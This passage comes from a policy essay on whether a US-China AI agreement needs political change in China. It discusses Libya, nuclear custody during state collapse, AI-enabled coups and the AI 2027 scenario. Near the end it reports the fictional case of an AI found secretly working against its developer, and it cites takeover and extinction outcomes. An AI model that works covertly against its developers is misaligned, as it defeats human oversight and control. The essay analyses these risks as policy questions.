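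Toner may have been right about American motives, since the allies were responding to Gaddafi's attacks on his own people. But North Korea also claimed that disarmament had left Libya vulnerable, and his reply did not address that. The allies would at least have hesitated to bomb a country with nuclear weapons.

North Korea's nuclear program predates the 2011 intervention in Libya. The North had already rejected a "Libya model" and tested a bomb in 2006, according to CFR's *Libya Model and What's Next North Korea* (2011). But the intervention turned Libya from a useful example for encouraging disarmament into an argument for keeping the bomb, because of what happened to Gaddafi. In 2005, a South Korean newspaper had reported that Seoul's foreign minister, Ban Ki-moon, went to Libya to ask Gaddafi to persuade Kim Jong Il to disarm, according to 38 North's *Libyan Lessons for North Korea* (2011).

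China is in a much safer position than Libya was, and a limit on AI training would not affect its nuclear weapons. Beijing would have more to fear from the inspections than from the limit itself. If Washington had declared that it wanted to end party rule, Chinese security officials would see provisions such as the whistleblower protections in MIRI's draft agreement as a way to recruit spies and dissidents.

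Such a fear could cancel the benefit of an agreement. In the invented payoffs used earlier, a government that puts the danger of losing control of AI at 5 percent gets 3 points if both countries hold back and 0 if both race. Suppose its leaders count their own overthrow as a loss of 20 points and think that signing the agreement raises the chance of overthrow by 15 percentage points. That is an expected loss of 3 points, so the agreement would be worth no more to them than the race.

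Beijing may not distinguish between encouraging openness and seeking to overthrow the party. Document No. 9, a 2013 party directive, listed constitutional democracy, civil society and Western ideas of journalism among the threats to party rule, and China's "path and system" is one of Xi's red lines. Washington could reduce this suspicion by asking for specific things an AI agreement needs, such as private interviews with engineers, and by leaving other criticism of China out of the agreement.

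### Weapons and AI models during a collapse

If party rule ended suddenly, somebody would have to keep control of China's nuclear weapons. The Soviet collapse is the best precedent. During the attempted coup of August 1991, the plotters cut off Gorbachev's communications, including those he needed to command nuclear forces. After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had thousands of warheads on their territory, all of which were in Russia by the end of 1996. The officers guarding them mostly kept obeying orders, the new governments cooperated, and the United States helped pay. Even so, in December 1994 Czech police seized 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in Prague.

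A violent collapse could go much worse. More than 40 percent of countries that undergo regime change imposed from abroad have a civil war within ten years, according to Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work*. In Libya, militias and looters took weapons from Gaddafi's arsenals, which had included about 20,000 portable anti-aircraft missiles. But the new government also found chemical weapons that he had never declared, so the fall of a secretive ruler can also expose violations.

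If the Chinese state collapsed, it could lose control of AI models more easily than of warheads. An engineer fleeing a Chinese laboratory could carry an unreleased model on a few hard drives. Running it on a large scale would still take many chips and a lot of electricity, both hard to obtain in a civil war. A collapse might therefore halt the training of new Chinese models while spreading existing ones to criminals and other governments.

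Generals or provincial leaders might also seize data centers and ignore promises Beijing had made. If an agreement were already in force, other countries could use its register of chips to decide where to look.

### Whether delay makes repression permanent

Supporters of political change can answer that delay is also risky, because AI may soon make dictatorship much harder to end. Even an absolute ruler currently depends on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders, as many did in Eastern Europe in 1989. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that leaders could replace military and government staff with AI systems loyal only to those leaders.

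Automating the army and police would repair one of the main weaknesses that Levitsky and Way find in aging revolutionary regimes. If later generations of Chinese officers are less willing to fire on crowds than the veterans of the revolution were, the party could use autonomous weapons instead. It might then survive an economic crisis or a disputed succession that would have brought it down before.

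This is a strong argument against simply waiting, since the party's hold on power could tighten in the meantime. It gives less support to trying to overthrow the party, because Washington has no reliable way to do that before such systems exist, and fear of overthrow would encourage the party to build them sooner. A limit on AI that covered more capable systems might slow the automation of repression, though it would leave today's censorship and surveillance in place. Forethought warns that AI-enabled coups could also happen in established democracies, so Americans have their own reasons to want such limits.

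A democratic China might also keep competing in AI. Its voters could be as eager as American voters for their country to lead in the technology, and its government could still be tempted to start a secret AI project.

### Agreement first, political change later

An agreement could also come before political change. The Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty more than two years before its Communist Party lost its monopoly on power. Levitsky and Way argue that outside threats help keep revolutionary elites united, and that this unity weakens as the threats recede. An agreement that made war less likely might therefore weaken the Chinese Communist Party's cohesion over time, while open American hostility would strengthen it. This is only an inference from their theory, and an AI agreement would not settle the dispute over Taiwan.

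In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, the United States and China make a deal, and political change in China comes after it. The American company OpenBrain finds evidence that its most advanced AI is working against it, and a whistleblower leaks this to the press in October 2027. A Chinese competitor is only two months behind, and some staff consider a last-minute treaty with China extreme and unlikely. In this ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to slow down, and the two countries make their deal later.

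The slowdown ending of AI 2027 shows that an American government could bargain with the Chinese Communist Party without first settling who should govern China. It cannot show how likely such a bargain is, because the writers chose what happened. They first wrote the other ending, in which the race continues, according to what seemed most plausible to them, and then wrote the slowdown as the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. Notes in AI 2027 state that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation and that, by this stage, the writers are guessing at the strategies of AI systems more capable than the best humans.

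Even the ending with a deal is not a clear success. 80,000 Hours describes the scenario's outcomes as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The group's later Plan A does not require political change in China for a deal either.
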